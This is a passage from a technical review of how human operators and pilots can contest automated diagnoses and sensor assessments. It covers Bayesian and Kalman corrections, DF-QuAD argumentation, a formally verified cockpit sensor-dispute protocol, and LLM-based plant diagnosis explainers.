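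The cop usually caught the robber faster when the person only answered questions than when they only volunteered information. However, there were few runs, and the researchers had prepared the cop's search strategy on the assumption that someone would answer its questions, which favoured the question-answering condition. The advantage also depends on the designer having thought of the right questions. A list of questions is unlikely to include whether a contractor left a drain valve open, so operators also need a way to report things they weren't asked about.

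At one point the person mistakenly reported several sightings in a row, and the cop's vague but reasonable belief quickly became definite and wrong. Burks and colleagues found that the cop recovered when the same person later gave correct information. In a plant, the controller may already have moved the inlet valve before the correction arrives.

### Correcting the sensor as well as the state

An operator who corrects only the estimated state may see the correction disappear within seconds. Many controllers estimate a quantity such as the level by moving the previous estimate part of the way towards each new reading:

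new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the controller responds to the reading. Suppose the true level is steady at 5 m, the drifting transmitter reads 3 m, and the gain is 0.3. The operator measures the level with a dipstick and resets the controller's estimate to 5 m.

| Updates since the reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
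|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated level (m) | 5.00 | 4.40 | 3.98 | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.34 |

Each update removes 30% of the remaining difference, so after five updates the estimate is back to about 3.3 m. The controller still assumes that the instrument is sound, and under that assumption it has correctly combined the operator's one measurement with five from the instrument.

In a Kalman filter, the standard method of this kind, the gain depends on how uncertain the current estimate is compared with the sensor. An operator who enters 5 m with high confidence would lower the gain for a while, so the correction would fade more slowly. But as long as the filter allows for unmeasured changes in the level, the estimate's uncertainty grows again between updates, the gain recovers, and the correction still fades.

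The operator must therefore also be able to contest the sensor. Marking the transmitter as faulty reduces its gain to zero. The controller then has to work out the level from the metered flows, whose small errors accumulate. Alternatively, the operator could tell the controller that the transmitter reads 2 m low, so the controller treats a reading of 3 m as 5 m. The estimate then stays at 5 m, at least until the transmitter drifts further.

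A more ambitious design would estimate the transmitter's error along with the level. The transmitter's readings alone aren't enough for this, because a reading of 3 m is equally consistent with a level of 3 m and an accurate transmitter, or a level of 5 m and a transmitter that reads 2 m low. An occasional dipstick measurement would distinguish the two cases.

The same problem affects the diagnosis as well as the level. Suppose the technician's check has lowered the belief in a leak to 0.50, but the controller does not allow for drift and treats each falling reading as separate evidence that favours a leak by 1.5 to 1. After five more readings, the belief is back up to 0.88. This is double counting again, because one fault in the transmitter produces all five readings. If the controller included drift among the possible causes, the readings would not favour a leak.

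The fading does protect the plant from an operator's mistaken reset. If the level really is 3 m, the estimate soon returns to that value. A wrong fault mark on the transmitter does not correct itself, which is another reason for the controller to keep the disputed reading.

### The objection as an argument

Operators usually object with a statement such as "that transmitter has drifted", rather than a pair of probabilities. The statement gives a reason to doubt the controller's evidence for a leak. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, can represent such objections directly. It treats pieces of information as arguments and records which arguments attack or support which others. For example, "the level is falling" supports "there is a leak", and "the transmitter is drifting" attacks "the level is falling". A scoring rule then calculates how acceptable each argument is, given all the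 others.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for using computational argumentation to contest AI decisions. Leofante and colleagues argue that contesting a decision requires four things: an explanation from the system, grounds from the person who objects, a way for the two to interact, and a way for the system to revise its decision-making when an objection succeeds. Argumentation researchers have methods for each, and Leofante and colleagues think the shared structure of attacks and supports could join these methods.

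They also distinguish between contesting a single output, the reasoning behind it, and the model as a whole. Their example is a loan model that rejects an applicant who has taken a career break. The applicant can dispute the rejection without seeing an explanation. To dispute the reasoning, the applicant has to know that the model counts any career break as a lack of continuous employment. A bank manager may object to that rule for all applicants. At the tank, an operator could similarly dispute the leak diagnosis, the use of the transmitter reading in reaching it, or the controller's general reliance on transmitters that nobody has calibrated for a year.

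Leofante and colleagues criticise common explanation methods for giving one answer and allowing no follow-up questions. A list of the most important inputs, for instance, does not show how the model used them. They acknowledge in this position paper that nobody has yet combined the separate methods into complete contestable systems, which would take considerable engineering. They favour argumentation because they think it fits the task, but they do not compare it with the alternatives in an experiment.

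### Scoring the tank dispute with DF-QuAD

DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) is a scoring rule that Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. The rule then calculates each argument's final strength in two steps, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters.

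The first step combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. If the attackers have strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, their combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

and it is 0 if there are no attackers. The same formula applies to supporters.

The second step compares the combined strength of the attackers, A, with that of the supporters, S. Let b be the base score.

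- If A and S are equal, the final strength is b.
- If S is greater, the final strength is b + (1 − b) × (S − A), which moves it towards 1.
- If A is greater, the final strength is b − b × (A − S), which moves it towards 0.

Suppose "leak" has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter, "level falling", with a base score of 0.8. The strength of "leak" is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the operator attacks "level falling" with "transmitter drifting", which has a base score of 0.75, the strength of "level falling" drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2, and the strength of "leak" drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

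If the operator were certain of the drift and the attack had a strength of 1, the supporter would fall to 0 and "leak" would return to its base score of 0.5. This attack could not lower the score further, which is sensible because discrediting the evidence for a leak does not show that the tank is sound. To bring the score below 0.5, the operator needs to attack "leak" directly. Adding "ground is dry" as an attacker at 0.6, alongside the original attack on the transmitter, lowers "leak" to 0.3.

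If the controller has a record that a technician calibrated the transmitter last week, it can use that record, with a strength of 0.8, to attack the operator's argument "transmitter drifting". That argument then falls from 0.75 to 0.15, "level falling" recovers to 0.68, and "leak" rises to 0.84 if the dry ground is left out. The operator can see which fact restored the diagnosis, and can object to it if the technician calibrated a different tank's transmitter.

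### Argument systems that researchers have built

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues had language models generate arguments for and against factual claims and give each argument a base score. They then used DF-QuAD to calculate each claim's strength, and counted the claim as true if its strength exceeded 0.5. In one example, a person noticed faulty reasoning in an attacking argument and reduced its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict from "false" to "true".

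The researchers proved that, in DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument that favours a claim, or adding a new argument in its favour, never lowers the claim's strength. Doing the same with an argument against the claim never raises it. A correction may still have no effect. For example, if "leak" had a second supporter with a strength of 1, the attack on "level falling" would not change the strength of "leak". A correction may also change a claim's strength without changing the verdict. The controller would still diagnose a leak after the operator's objection reduced its strength to 0.6, because that is above the 0.5 threshold.

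The argument systems were about as accurate as asking a language model to reason step by step, though this varied by model and dataset. With the largest model tested, the best argument version scored 83% on medical claims, and step-by-step reasoning scored 85%. The advantage of the argument systems is that the explanation the user sees determines the verdict, as EASA's objective on valid explanations requires. But the explanation covers only the calculation, and doesn't show why the language model produced those arguments or gave them those scores.

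*MArgE* (2025) extends the approach by merging arguments that several language models generate separately. Models with similar training may share misconceptions, so their agreement calls for the same caution as agreement between two technicians who looked at the same patch of ground.

In these systems, a correction applies to one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) makes corrections carry over to later cases. Its system, ArgEval, reads guidelines in advance and builds a general set of arguments for each option, along with the conditions under which each argument applies. For each case, it removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and scores the rest. Correcting a general argument therefore affects the assessment of every future case to which it applies.

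The researchers tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using 360 artificial patient descriptions. They took a moderately accurate version and picked one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. To correct this, they slightly adjusted the scores of arguments about a radiotherapy dose and clarified the definitions the system used to recognise when surgery was unsafe. Across all patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as the underlying language model achieved on its own.

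This is the best evidence so far that one objection can repair a recurring error. However, the researchers made the corrections themselves, knowing the right answers, and the 360 patients were all combinations of the same five characteristics. Dejl and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians would find the faulty arguments. On a plant, a similar correction could lower the score of "level falling" for every tank whose transmitter is overdue for calibration, and a mistaken correction would affect just as many tanks. Such a change alters the controller's general decision logic, so it should probably go through the controlled update process that EASA describes rather than be made by an operator during a shift.

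### What each method needs

A Bayesian controller needs a list of possible causes and the probability of each report under each cause. A plant can estimate these probabilities by counting how often technicians missed leaks that were later confirmed, but leaks are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. If technicians missed one of ten known leaks, the best estimate of the miss rate is 0.1, but the true rate could plausibly be over 0.4. With a miss rate of 0.1, the "no leak" report would lower the controller's probability of a leak from 0.90 to 0.50, but with a rate of 0.4 it would lower it only to 0.80. Also, no report can raise the probability of a cause that is missing from the list, such as an open drain valve.

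An argument graph can incorporate an objection that nobody foresaw, as long as someone decides what it attacks and how strong it is. The weakness is in the scores, which in the systems described above come from asking a language model for a percentage. A final strength of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of such tanks are leaking. The result also depends heavily on the base score of the main claim. If "leak" started at 0.001 instead of 0.5, to reflect how rare leaks are, the level reading would still raise it to 0.80, but the operator's attack would then reduce it to 0.20 instead of 0.6, which would overturn the diagnosis. The operator may never see the base score that makes this difference.

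Argument graphs can also count the same evidence twice. If the controller lists "level falling" and "tank will run empty" as separate supporters at 0.8 each, although both rely on the same transmitter, "leak" rises to 0.98. An operator who attacks only the first supporter reduces "leak" to 0.92. If the graph showed the transmitter reading once, with both arguments depending on it, a single objection to that reading would affect both.

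### A confident operator who is wrong

An operator could be convinced that the tank isn't leaking when it is. If a Bayesian controller lets operators state their own reliability, this operator could claim to be right 99% of the time and push the belief in a leak from 0.90 to 0.08. Repeating the report in different words would have a similar effect if the controller counted each version as separate evidence. The controller could prevent much of this by using the operator's record instead of their stated confidence and by tracing each report to its original observation. It also helps to ask what the operator saw rather than what they concluded, because the plant can investigate the likelihood ratio of an observation such as "the ground is dry".

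With DF-QuAD, the operator could give "transmitter drifting" a score of 1 or attack the diagnosis with many weak arguments. Five direct attacks on "leak" at 0.3 each have a combined strength of 0.83, enough to outweigh "level falling" at 0.8 and bring the diagnosis just below 0.5. Merging arguments that rest on the same observation, and taking scores from records where possible, would be better than limiting the number of arguments, since an operator may have five good ones.

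In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) present a tool that could make this kind of abuse easier. Their argument graphs also give each attack or support a weight for its relevance. The user picks the strength a claim should have, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the claim reaches it. This is reasonable for film recommendations, one of the tool's intended uses, because what is right depends on the user's preferences. They tested it on artificial graphs, some modelled on recommendation systems.

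For a diagnosis, the algorithm works backwards from the conclusion. An operator who wanted "leak" at 0.6 could get it by having the algorithm cut the weight of "level falling" to 0.25. The argument about drift gives the same result, but here the operator has given no reason that a technician could check. Yin and colleagues also calculate how sensitive a claim is to each weight, which would be useful on a plant because it could show an operator which evidence is most worth checking.

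Neither calculation depends on how forcefully an operator speaks, whereas a language model can change its answer under pressure alone. That protection is lost if a language model converts the operator's objection into a score for the calculation and raises the score because the operator insists. The plant should therefore store the operator's own words next to the score, so that the next shift can check the score against them.

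## A formally verified protocol for disputing a sensor assessment

Bayesian and argumentation methods calculate what effect an operator's objection should have. A working system also needs rules for when the operator can object, how long the system waits for an answer and what it does if none comes. With NASA funding, engineers at Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology wrote such rules for a cockpit assistant. They checked the rules with formal verification, which mathematically proves that a model of a system always has a certain property.

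The assistant is meant for urban air mobility, or short passenger flights in and around cities. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, AHMIIAS, in which the assistant acts as copilot and the human pilot makes the final decisions. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, LEIAS, which learns when the pilot wants warnings and can act when the pilot doesn't answer.

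### How the protocol works

The aircraft has three sources of position data: GPS, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and an inertial measurement unit, or IMU (which tracks the aircraft's movements). Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable while the other two still work. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The assistant compares the three positions. It rates a sensor as reliable if its position is close enough, horizontally and vertically, to that of at least one other sensor. How close depends on the aircraft's height above the ground.
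2. If the sensor in use is unreliable, the assistant warns the pilot and recommends a reliable one.
3. The pilot agrees or disagrees that the sensor is unreliable.
4. If the pilot agrees, the assistant switches to the recommended sensor. If the pilot disagrees, it keeps the current one.
5. In the 2025 version, if the pilot has not answered after five seconds, the assistant can switch by itself, depending on the size of the error.

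The 2025 display marks all three positions on a map so the pilot can see how far apart they are. It also describes the gap in everyday terms, such as within a building, within a block or across town, next to a bar that shows how severe the gap is.

The comparison in step 1 is a majority vote, and the majority can be wrong. Suppose the lidar and IMU positions agree to within 10 metres and the GPS position is 200 metres from both. The assistant will rate GPS as unreliable, even if the other two share an error and GPS is correct. Ganeriwala and colleagues assume that lidar and the IMU are the better sensors in this scenario, but acknowledge that these can also fail. A pilot who recognises a building below has evidence that the assistant lacks, like the operator who sees dry ground under the tank.

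However, the pilot's disagreement affects only which sensor the aircraft uses. In the 2021 version, the reliability rating depends entirely on the three positions, so the assistant still rates GPS as unreliable after the pilot rejects that rating. Contesting the assessment therefore has the same effect as overriding it.

The pilot also can't start a dispute. In the 2021 model, the pilot answers only after the assistant has reported a sensor as unreliable. A pilot who believes that lidar and the IMU are both wrong can refuse to leave GPS, but if the aircraft is already using lidar, the protocol has no message for reporting that lidar is wrong too.

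### Contracts between the pilot and the assistant

The engineers described each part of the system with an assume-guarantee contract, using loonwerks' *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*. The assumptions are what a part expects from its surroundings, and the guarantees are limits on its own behaviour. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), an earlier application of AGREE, compares this to buying parts from suppliers. If every part meets its specification, and the specifications fit together, the whole should work.

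AGREE checks whether the guarantees of the parts together imply a property of the whole. It uses k-induction, which proves that the property holds for the first k time steps and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. The proof covers sequences of any length, not just those someone has simulated.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the pilot a contract too. The pilot guarantees to agree or disagree one time step after each report of an unreliable sensor. The assistant guarantees to keep the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and there is a recommended replacement. From these and other guarantees, they proved nine properties of the team. The most important one for disputes says when an unreliable sensor may remain in use. At least one of these conditions must be true:

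- the pilot disagreed that the sensor is unreliable
- the sensor has only just become unreliable, in the current time step
- no reliable sensor was available in the previous time step

If the current sensor was already unreliable in the previous step and a reliable alternative was available, the assistant will have reported the problem and recommended the alternative, so the pilot must now answer. If the pilot agrees, the assistant switches. The unreliable sensor can therefore stay in use only if the pilot disagrees.

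In the formal version of the property, the disagreement must occur in the current time step. If a pilot disagrees once and then goes back to flying, the property would fail at the next step unless the interface stores the answer and keeps submitting it. Designers would then have to decide when a stored answer should expire, since the pilot may have judged a small error that has since grown.

### What happens when the pilot says nothing

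The 2021 study left the handling of late and missing answers for later work. Ganeriwala and colleagues then used AMASE, an extension of AGREE for analysing faults, to see what happens if the pilot breaks the contract by staying silent. AMASE found a two-step counterexample, which is a sequence of events in which the property fails.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
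| Assistant's rating of sensor 1 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Size of the error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Does the property hold? | Yes, because the sensor has only just become unreliable | No |

At step 0 the assistant recommended sensor 2, a reliable alternative. At step 1 the aircraft is still using sensor 1, although the pilot never disagreed and the error has grown.

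The counterexample shows that the switching rule and the property treat silence differently. The rule requires agreement, so silence has the same effect as refusal. But the property permits an unreliable sensor only after an actual refusal, because then somebody has judged that the sensor is good enough. Silence doesn't show that anyone has made this judgement, since the pilot may be busy, may have missed the warning, or may be looking out of the window to check it.

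Treating silence as consent has its own risk, because the assistant may abandon a good sensor while the pilot is still checking. Suppose a warning is right with probability p and the two sensors differ by d metres. Keeping the current sensor causes an error of d if the warning is right, and switching causes the same error if the warning is wrong. An automatic switch also has a cost, c, because the pilot may not notice it. Switching is then better on average if

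(2p − 1) × d > c

If c is equivalent to 40 metres of error and warnings are right 90% of the time, the assistant should switch when the sensors differ by more than 50 metres. If warnings are right only 60% of the time, the threshold is 200 metres. If warnings are wrong more often than right, the assistant should never switch without an answer. These figures are illustrative, but the default should probably depend on both the size of the error and the record of past warnings.

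The five-second rule depends on the size of the error. Ganeriwala and colleagues let the assistant switch if the error is "within a safety threshold", which could mean that it is small enough to be safe. But they use almost the same phrase for the most severe range of errors, in which the assistant always warns the pilot, so the rule probably applies only to severe errors. If so, it wouldn't fix the counterexample, where the errors are at the intermediate levels 1 and 2. Silence would count as consent for severe errors but as refusal for intermediate ones.

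This is a reasonable compromise, but Ganeriwala and colleagues report no proof that the property still holds once the assistant can switch by itself. They also give no pilot data to support choosing five seconds.

### Learning from disagreement

The 2025 assistant sorts errors into four ranges. It never warns in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In the two ranges between them, levels 1 and 2, it learns from the pilot's responses, separately for each sensor. Accepting a warning makes similar warnings more likely, and rejecting it makes them less likely.

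The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, keeping one score for "warn" and another for "do not warn". In training, it received +1 when its choice matched the pilot's preference and −1 when it didn't. Training lasted 50 trials, and the scores settled after about 35, according to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), NASA's account of this and related projects. The final scores depended on the starting values, and the engineers had no firm rule for when to stop training.

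Repeated disputes could therefore suppress a valid warning at levels 1 and 2. In a simplified version, suppose "warn" scores 0.5, "do not warn" scores 0, and each rejection moves the "warn" score 30% of the way towards −1. The "warn" score drops to 0.05 after one rejection and to about −0.27 after two, so the assistant stops warning after the second rejection.

The warning may then be hard to restore. During training, the assistant was also penalised for staying quiet when the pilot wanted a warning, because the experimenters knew the pilot's preference in every trial. In flight, the pilot can accept or reject only the warnings that appear, so once the assistant stops giving a warning, the pilot cannot accept it unless the assistant occasionally tries it again.

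Part of the problem is that pilots can reject a warning for different reasons. A pilot may reject a GPS warning because lidar is at fault this time, or because an error of one block doesn't matter while cruising. The assistant treats both as a preference for fewer GPS warnings, but the same error could matter a great deal when landing on a rooftop. Neogi and colleagues report fewer false alarms when the assistant could learn different preferences for different phases of flight. This would also keep a rejection while cruising from muting a warning during landing. Asking the pilot for a reason would help when lidar is at fault.

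Learning each level separately can also produce odd results. One set of pilot preferences in Ganeriwala and colleagues' paper has the assistant warn about GPS errors at level 1 but not at level 2, where the errors are larger. A designer could rule this out by requiring the assistant to warn about larger errors whenever it warns about smaller ones.

The fixed safety range limits the damage because no number of rejections can mute a warning about a severe error. But muting an earlier warning still leaves the pilot less time to respond. If the error grows by one unit every ten seconds and the safety range starts six units above level 2, muting level 2 delays the warning by a minute. The safety range also depends on the discrepancy between sensors, so it offers no protection when all three are wrong by the same amount. The pilot can still reject a severe warning and keep using a bad sensor.

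The display shows what the assistant has learned by colouring each section of the severity bar red if the assistant will warn at that severity and green if it won't. This lets a pilot notice a muted warning before it is needed. It would be especially useful to a pilot who takes over an assistant that someone else trained, because the assistant does not yet adapt to different pilots, which Ganeriwala and colleagues leave for future work.

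### What the proofs cover

The proofs establish that the team has the nine properties if the assistant and the pilot both keep to their contracts. AGREE doesn't check whether they do. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains that AGREE assumes the lowest-level contracts are true, so engineers must verify them by other means, and mistakes there can invalidate the result.

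Bhattacharyya and colleagues translated the assistant's program into the language of another verification tool, nuXmv, and checked 24 queries about the unreliable-sensor scenario. This exposed several mistakes. The program didn't handle the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because another part of the software was doing so. It also recommended a new sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable, although its contract required that check. One wrongly declared variable made false properties appear to be proved, so a successful proof can be a sign of an error in the model.

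The two sets of proofs don't fully connect. The contract refers to a recommended sensor, but the 2021 program didn't represent one, so the engineers checked the closest equivalent they could express. They acknowledge that it captures the contract's intent rather than its exact meaning.

Learning adds another gap. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team proved every requirement again after adding the learning function. But the contracts require only that a sensor count as reliable in the normal range and unreliable in the safety range, and the model leaves out how the pilot's answers change future warnings. If the assistant learns to accept a level 2 error and rates the sensor as reliable, the property about unreliable sensors no longer applies, so the assistant could mute a valid warning without violating it.

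There is no equivalent check for the pilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that they can't impose requirements on a person, and suggest testing the pilot's contract in a simulator. An interface can enforce parts of the contract, for example by greying out a button when the command makes no sense, but it can't make a busy pilot answer. Neither study reports a test with human pilots. The assistant flew in X-Plane, a flight simulator, but a script supplied the pilot's answers in the 2025 learning experiments, and some of the later simulations had no pilot input at all.

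The script applied a fixed rule, unaffected by fatigue, that called for a warning whenever the error reached level 2. The experiments therefore show that the assistant can learn a consistent preference, but they don't show that pilots have one. Neogi and colleagues warn that crews don't always react to failures as designers expect, and that designers should consider response time before relying on a pilot to deal with a fault. They also describe a separate computer simulation in which team members put off monitoring when their workload rose. If pilots do the same, they will be silent most often when they are busiest.

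Researchers could put a more realistic pilot into the model. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) finds that models of human thinking can capture why people make errors, so the engineer doesn't have to add each error by hand, but that their complexity makes them harder to verify. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) proposes learning a simplified version of such a model and refining it whenever a simulation contradicts it.

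Soar's *Publications*, a list of work using the software behind the assistant, includes a 2026 paper by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues on translating these models into PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities. Engineers could use PRISM to work out how often a pilot would miss the five-second deadline, as well as what happens when one does. The result would depend on measurements of how quickly real pilots respond.

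## Prototypes that explain a plant diagnosis on request

The cockpit protocol lets a pilot accept or reject a warning, but not ask for the reasoning behind it. Engineers have built several prototypes that answer such questions about a process. An early one puts the answers on a display that the operator can explore. Since 2024, researchers have also connected language models to diagnostic programs and controllers so operators can type their questions.

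### The MPC Elucidator

A model predictive controller uses a model of the process to predict the effects of possible control moves. About once a minute it works out the best state for the plant to settle in, plans a series of moves towards that state, carries out one of them and starts again. The plan must keep many temperatures, flows and pressures within limits, so an operator may see the feed rate drop without knowing which limit caused it.

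Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, found that the usual displays for these controllers, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, gave operators poor support for monitoring and diagnosis. Three of the Elucidator's four designers, Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer (2005), also patented a display in *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*. The patented display seems to be the Elucidator or a closely related design, because lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* use its ten gauge symbols and cite the 2002 paper.

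The patented display works as a layered visual explanation. An overview shows a tiny trend line for each variable, so the lines are flat when the plant is steady and a disturbed variable stands out. A matrix shows how strongly each variable the controller can move affects each one it must control. Selecting a variable brings up its history, its limits and the controller's predictions for it.

The matrix also shows whether the controller has any room left to work:

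degrees of freedom = adjustable variables not at a limit − controlled variables at a set point, at a limit or beyond one

Suppose six valves are free to move and five controlled variables are at their limits, which leaves one degree of freedom. If operators narrow the limits on two valves until neither can move, the degrees of freedom drop to −1, and the controller can no longer keep everything within its limits.

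An operator can drag a limit to a new value and press "What If" to see the predicted effect. "Enter" then sends the new limit to the controller, and "Restore" brings back the old one. The interface also prompts the operator to log a reason. The controller uses the new limit in its next calculation, but this doesn't correct its assessment of the plant.

Suppose, for example, that the storage tank's transmitter reads 2 m low and the operator wants to keep the real level below 5 m. An upper limit of 3 m would work until a technician repaired the transmitter, but it would then hold the real level below 3 m until somebody remembered to change it.

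Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, describe the same problem in refineries. Staff tighten limits because of an instrument fault, conditions take days or weeks to return to normal, and nobody loosens the limits. Industry contacts told them that plants had adopted the Elucidator less widely than expected, and they found that commercial software still had many of the problems the Elucidator addressed.

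### How PRO-AID finds a faulty sensor

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the US that uses separate programs for diagnosis and explanation. PRO-AID diagnoses faults from physical models and plant data, and GPT-4, a language model, explains the diagnosis.

PRO-AID contains equations that the sensor readings should satisfy when everything works. For example, the heat one stream loses in a heat exchanger should match the heat the other gains. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. If a residual is too large to be measurement noise, at least one sensor or component in that equation must be faulty. PRO-AID then compares the set of failed equations with the set that each possible fault would cause to fail.

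A single equation is often not enough to tell faults apart. The storage tank has only one, which relates the level to the metered flows, and either a leak or a drifting transmitter would violate it. PRO-AID can distinguish such faults only where it has several overlapping equations. Some of its equations use virtual sensors, which are values calculated from other measurements.

Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added 10 °C to the output of TC 117, a temperature sensor at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five equations failed. They used these temperature sensors:

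| Failed equation | TC 114 | TC 116 | TC 117 | TC 119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If only one sensor is faulty, it can't be TC 114, because R3 fails without using it. In the same way, R5's failure rules out TC 119 and R6's rules out TC 116, which leaves TC 117. The five failed equations all use a flow meter, so they can't rule that out. R4, which did not fail, probably does, because the pattern suggests that it replaces TC 117 with a virtual sensor but keeps the flow meter. A faulty flow meter would then have made R4 fail too.

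### Asking GPT-4 about the diagnosis

A program connecting PRO-AID to GPT-4 stores which sensors each equation depends on and which faults would disturb it. The program gives GPT-4 this background along with recent data and PRO-AID's diagnosis. The operator can then ask for an explanation of the fault, ask a question in their own words, or request an analysis of one sensor's data.

When Dave and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the fault, it correctly named TC 117 and listed the five failed equations with their inputs. They then asked why the system had ruled out the other faults. GPT-4 answered that each of those would have triggered a different set of residuals.

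This is true, but it gives an operator who suspects TC 116 nothing to check. The operator needs to know that R6 fails even though it does not use TC 116. They could then challenge something specific, such as the accuracy of the virtual sensor in R6. PRO-AID already has this information, so it could give a better answer without improving its diagnosis.

The demonstration involved one artificial fault in one sensor, and the researchers asked the questions themselves. It shows that the two programs can work together, but not how often the answers would be right or whether operators would spot a bad one.

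### Tracing failures through a knowledge graph

Operators also need to know how a fault affects the rest of the plant. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) use a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, to determine these effects. Their graph divides the plant's overall goal into functions, the functions into subfunctions, and the subfunctions into components with conditions for success. An AND gate means a function needs everything below it, and an OR gate means any one item is enough.

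When an operator asks what a component's failure would affect, GPT-4 selects a program that traces the graph upward. At an AND gate, the program multiplies the probabilities that the items below will work. At an OR gate, it calculates the probability that at least one will. If the operator asks how a function can succeed, a different program traces downward and lists the smallest sets of components that would suffice.

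The test case was a simplified version of the system that supplies emergency cooling water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. It has three storage tanks under an AND gate. Suppose each tank has a 0.99 probability of working, so the probability that all three work is about 0.97. If one tank's probability drops to 0.10, the combined probability also drops to about 0.10. If the model mistakenly used an OR gate, the combined probability would stay above 0.999, and the operator would get the false impression that the failure hardly mattered.

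Mistakes like this can happen because GPT-4 also builds the graph, from a written description of the plant. On average over five attempts, it got 30.8 of the 33 gates right and produced 2.2 that were invented or misrepresented the description, even though further calls to the language model checked each stage. Marandi and colleagues therefore want experts to review the graph, and warn that one missing element can break a chain of reasoning.

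### Asking a learned controller about alternatives

A controller trained by trial and error may have no equations or graph to consult. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a question-answering system for such a controller. The controller runs two pumps in a simulation of four connected water tanks to keep the levels in the two lower tanks on target. Because the tanks share the pumped water, correcting one level can disturb the other.

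A language model matches each question to a calculation. For "why" questions, the system estimates how much each input contributed to the pump settings. For questions about the controller's goals, it simulates the next few minutes and shows which objectives improve and when. For "what if" and "why not" questions, it simulates an alternative and compares the results.

The alternative can be a specific pump voltage, a different control strategy or a description such as "more conservative". For a more conservative alternative, the system smooths the controller's settings:

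new setting = previous new setting + α × (controller's setting − previous new setting)

If α is 0.3 and the controller's output jumps from 2 to 4 volts and stays there, the alternative moves to 2.6, 3.0 and then 3.3 volts. For a different strategy, one language model writes the control program, another checks it against the request, and a third helps fix errors.

In one example, the level in a tank briefly moved away from its new target. Kim and colleagues asked what would happen if the controller did the opposite. In simulation, this helped that tank but caused a larger disturbance in a second one and made overall control worse. This result would give an operator who had objected to the controller's action a good reason to drop the objection.

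A simulation is less helpful when the operator disputes the diagnosis. Suppose the operator of the storage tank asks what would happen if the inlet valve closed. A simulation that assumes a leak would predict an empty tank, which would make the mistaken diagnosis seem better supported. The operator would need a second simulation that assumes a drifting transmitter. TalkToAgent's alternatives change the controller's action or strategy, but not its assumptions about faults.

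The system also has a setting for the maximum length of an explanation, and its instructions to the language model include a warning that too much information may distract users. Only experiments with users can show which length works best.

### When the answer doesn't match the calculation

A fluent explanation may misreport what the diagnostic program or controller computed, in which case it would fail EASA's objective on valid explanations. The published tests of these prototypes mostly measure whether the language model chose the right calculation, which is an earlier step.

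Kim and colleagues tested this with 90 questions, repeated ten times. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model they tested was correct 85.0% of the time without examples. Marandi and colleagues ran 60 questions five times. The language model chose the right type of task and produced valid inputs for an average of 58 of the 60.

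These are good results, but neither study scored how well the final wording matched the calculation. Kim and colleagues judged a few explanations by reading them. The best available evidence on faithfulness is therefore the few answers that researchers have printed in full, and some of these have problems.

In the Argonne demonstration, Dave and colleagues asked GPT-4 about TC 119, a healthy sensor. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the sensor was operating normally, but the evidence it gave suggested a fault. It said the readings were becoming "less consistent over time" and noted a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal is spread across frequencies. It had treated the same change in TC 117 as a possible sign of a fault. GPT-4 may have taken its conclusion from PRO-AID's diagnosis and then described the statistics without using them.

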